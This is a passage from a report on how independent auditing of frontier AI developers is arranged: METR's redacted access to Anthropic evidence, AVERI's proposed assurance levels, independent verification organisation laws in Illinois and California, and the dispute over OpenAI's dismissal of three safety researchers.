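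METR probably learned much more under the October terms than it could have from a written report, but readers have to take more of the result on trust. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together. Readers can do without the details when the evidence is clear, but they would want a second expert to look at evidence on which experts might reasonably disagree.

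The Forum's conditions might not have changed much here. They permit redactions for intellectual property, and Anthropic could probably describe information that would help its competitors that way. The time limit on redaction would keep a company from holding up a report, but it would not require the company to release what it removed.

### AVERI's levels of assurance

AVERI, the institute that graded the answers in the Gemini test, wants auditors to state how much they accepted without verifying. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels.

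At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The first level, AAL-1, corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for advanced AI in general. AAL-2, which they recommend as the next goal for the leading companies, requires more private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

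Readers would learn more from the levels than from the word "independent." An auditor with no ties to a company would still have to report a low level if they saw only what the company chose to show.

Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the auditing team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Much as in a clean room for programmers, a few people see the secrets and their colleagues work from whatever those few may pass on. Another suggestion is to have an AI model summarise documents that are too sensitive to share. Somebody then has to decide who controls the model, because a company that writes its instructions could influence what the auditors read.

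The paper proposes requiring auditors to disclose financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move between AI companies and auditing, in either direction. A cooling-off period would cover the recent jobs that AEF-1's employment question misses. It would also make Andy wait before accepting his sister's offer, though he might still write a favorable report with the offer in mind.

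Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Being able to choose helps a company even when every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If the company were randomly assigned one auditor, the flaw would go undetected 20% of the time. If it could consult three and hire the least worried, the chance that at least one would miss the flaw would be $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%, assuming their mistakes are independent.

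They consider it urgent to find ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. To check the auditors themselves, they propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It would oversee AVERI and the evaluators that employ several of the paper's other contributors, so they are proposing a constraint on their own organisations.

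### Independent verification organisations and the law

American lawmakers have taken up a related idea, the independent verification organisation (IVO), a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) worry that companies are signing agreements with evaluators they chose themselves before anyone has built the institutions to supervise them. They think evaluators who work inside the companies are easier to capture, whereas Apollo Research considers working inside the companies necessary for finding the most serious problems.

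Under the proposal, a separate body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs and check that they continue to qualify. This body could be part of a government agency or stand alone. Each finding would apply only to a particular version of a system and particular uses, so a new version would need a new review. This limit is sensible, but it brings the evaluator back to the same company every few months, which makes future access even more valuable to the evaluator.

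Kalkar and colleagues would separate who pays from who evaluates by paying qualified IVOs through a fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would both accredit and fund evaluators. Under either arrangement, companies could bear the cost without choosing their auditor, as long as the fund's managers chose instead. Those managers would then need conflict-of-interest rules of their own.

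Kalkar and colleagues also summarise the new laws. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to undergo an annual audit of how they assess catastrophic risks, starting in 2028. The auditors must be qualified and independent of the developer. If "independent" means only that the auditor isn't employed by the developer, a company could still hire the most lenient firm it can find and drop it after a harsh report.

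California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets organisations apply to a state agency for designation as IVOs by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods. Unlike Illinois, which makes companies obtain an audit, California does not require developers to use an IVO. A companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five IVOs.

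A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would combine the two approaches. It would require large developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce.

In Europe, companies can voluntarily sign a code of practice for general-purpose AI to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act, which applies to them whether they sign or not. The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on outside evaluators of the models that pose the greatest risks, where the question of who counts as independent came up. The resulting report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, covers both the evaluators' qualifications and their independence. The report is not binding, but it can inform later rules.

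### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Companies enforce their own rules about information. On 1 October 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story from 9 October, gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called them a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details.

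The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. OpenAI itself had brought in METR to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

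An outsider can't tell who is right without seeing the policies, the messages and any instructions the researchers had about what they could share. Someone authorised to talk to an evaluator can still reveal too much, and a company can use a vague confidentiality rule against an employee who has embarrassed it.

Banks reduce this uncertainty by approving and recording each wall crossing. An AI company and its evaluator could keep a similar register of which employees may speak to the evaluator and which subjects they may not discuss, with a copy held by a third party. If the company later accused someone of a breach, the third party could check the accusation against the register. Employees would need general permission to answer routine questions, because someone who has to ask before every answer is unlikely to volunteer anything.

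The Forum's letter calls for candid conversations between evaluators and staff and for protection against retaliation, but the protection it describes covers the evaluators, not the employees who talk to them. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about their dismissals had discouraged others from speaking openly. If so, METR or Apollo could have full access to a company's systems and still miss what its staff would once have mentioned informally.

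The table compares what each set of rules promises with the checks behind it as of early December 2026.

| Rules | Promised | Documented | Inspected | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | No control by the tested company, and disclosure of conflicts | The evaluator completes a checklist | Critics compare the answers with public records | Mainly through bad publicity |
| Anthropic's terms with METR, November 2026 | METR may say that Anthropic redacted evidence | METR publishes a table of what it could and could not discuss | METR sees the hidden evidence, but readers do not | Mainly through bad publicity |
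| Proposals by Brundage and colleagues | Cooling-off periods and no shopping for auditors | Standard reports that give an assurance level | A new body would oversee auditors | Auditors could lose accreditation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large developers | First audits due from 2028 | Outside professionals will audit developers | No audit duty to breach before 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Designated evaluators are expert and independent | Evaluators submit evidence to the state | A state agency decides who qualifies | No penalty for developers that use no IVO |
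| OpenAI's confidentiality policies | Staff protect sensitive information | Company policies | OpenAI investigates its own staff | Three researchers lost their jobs |
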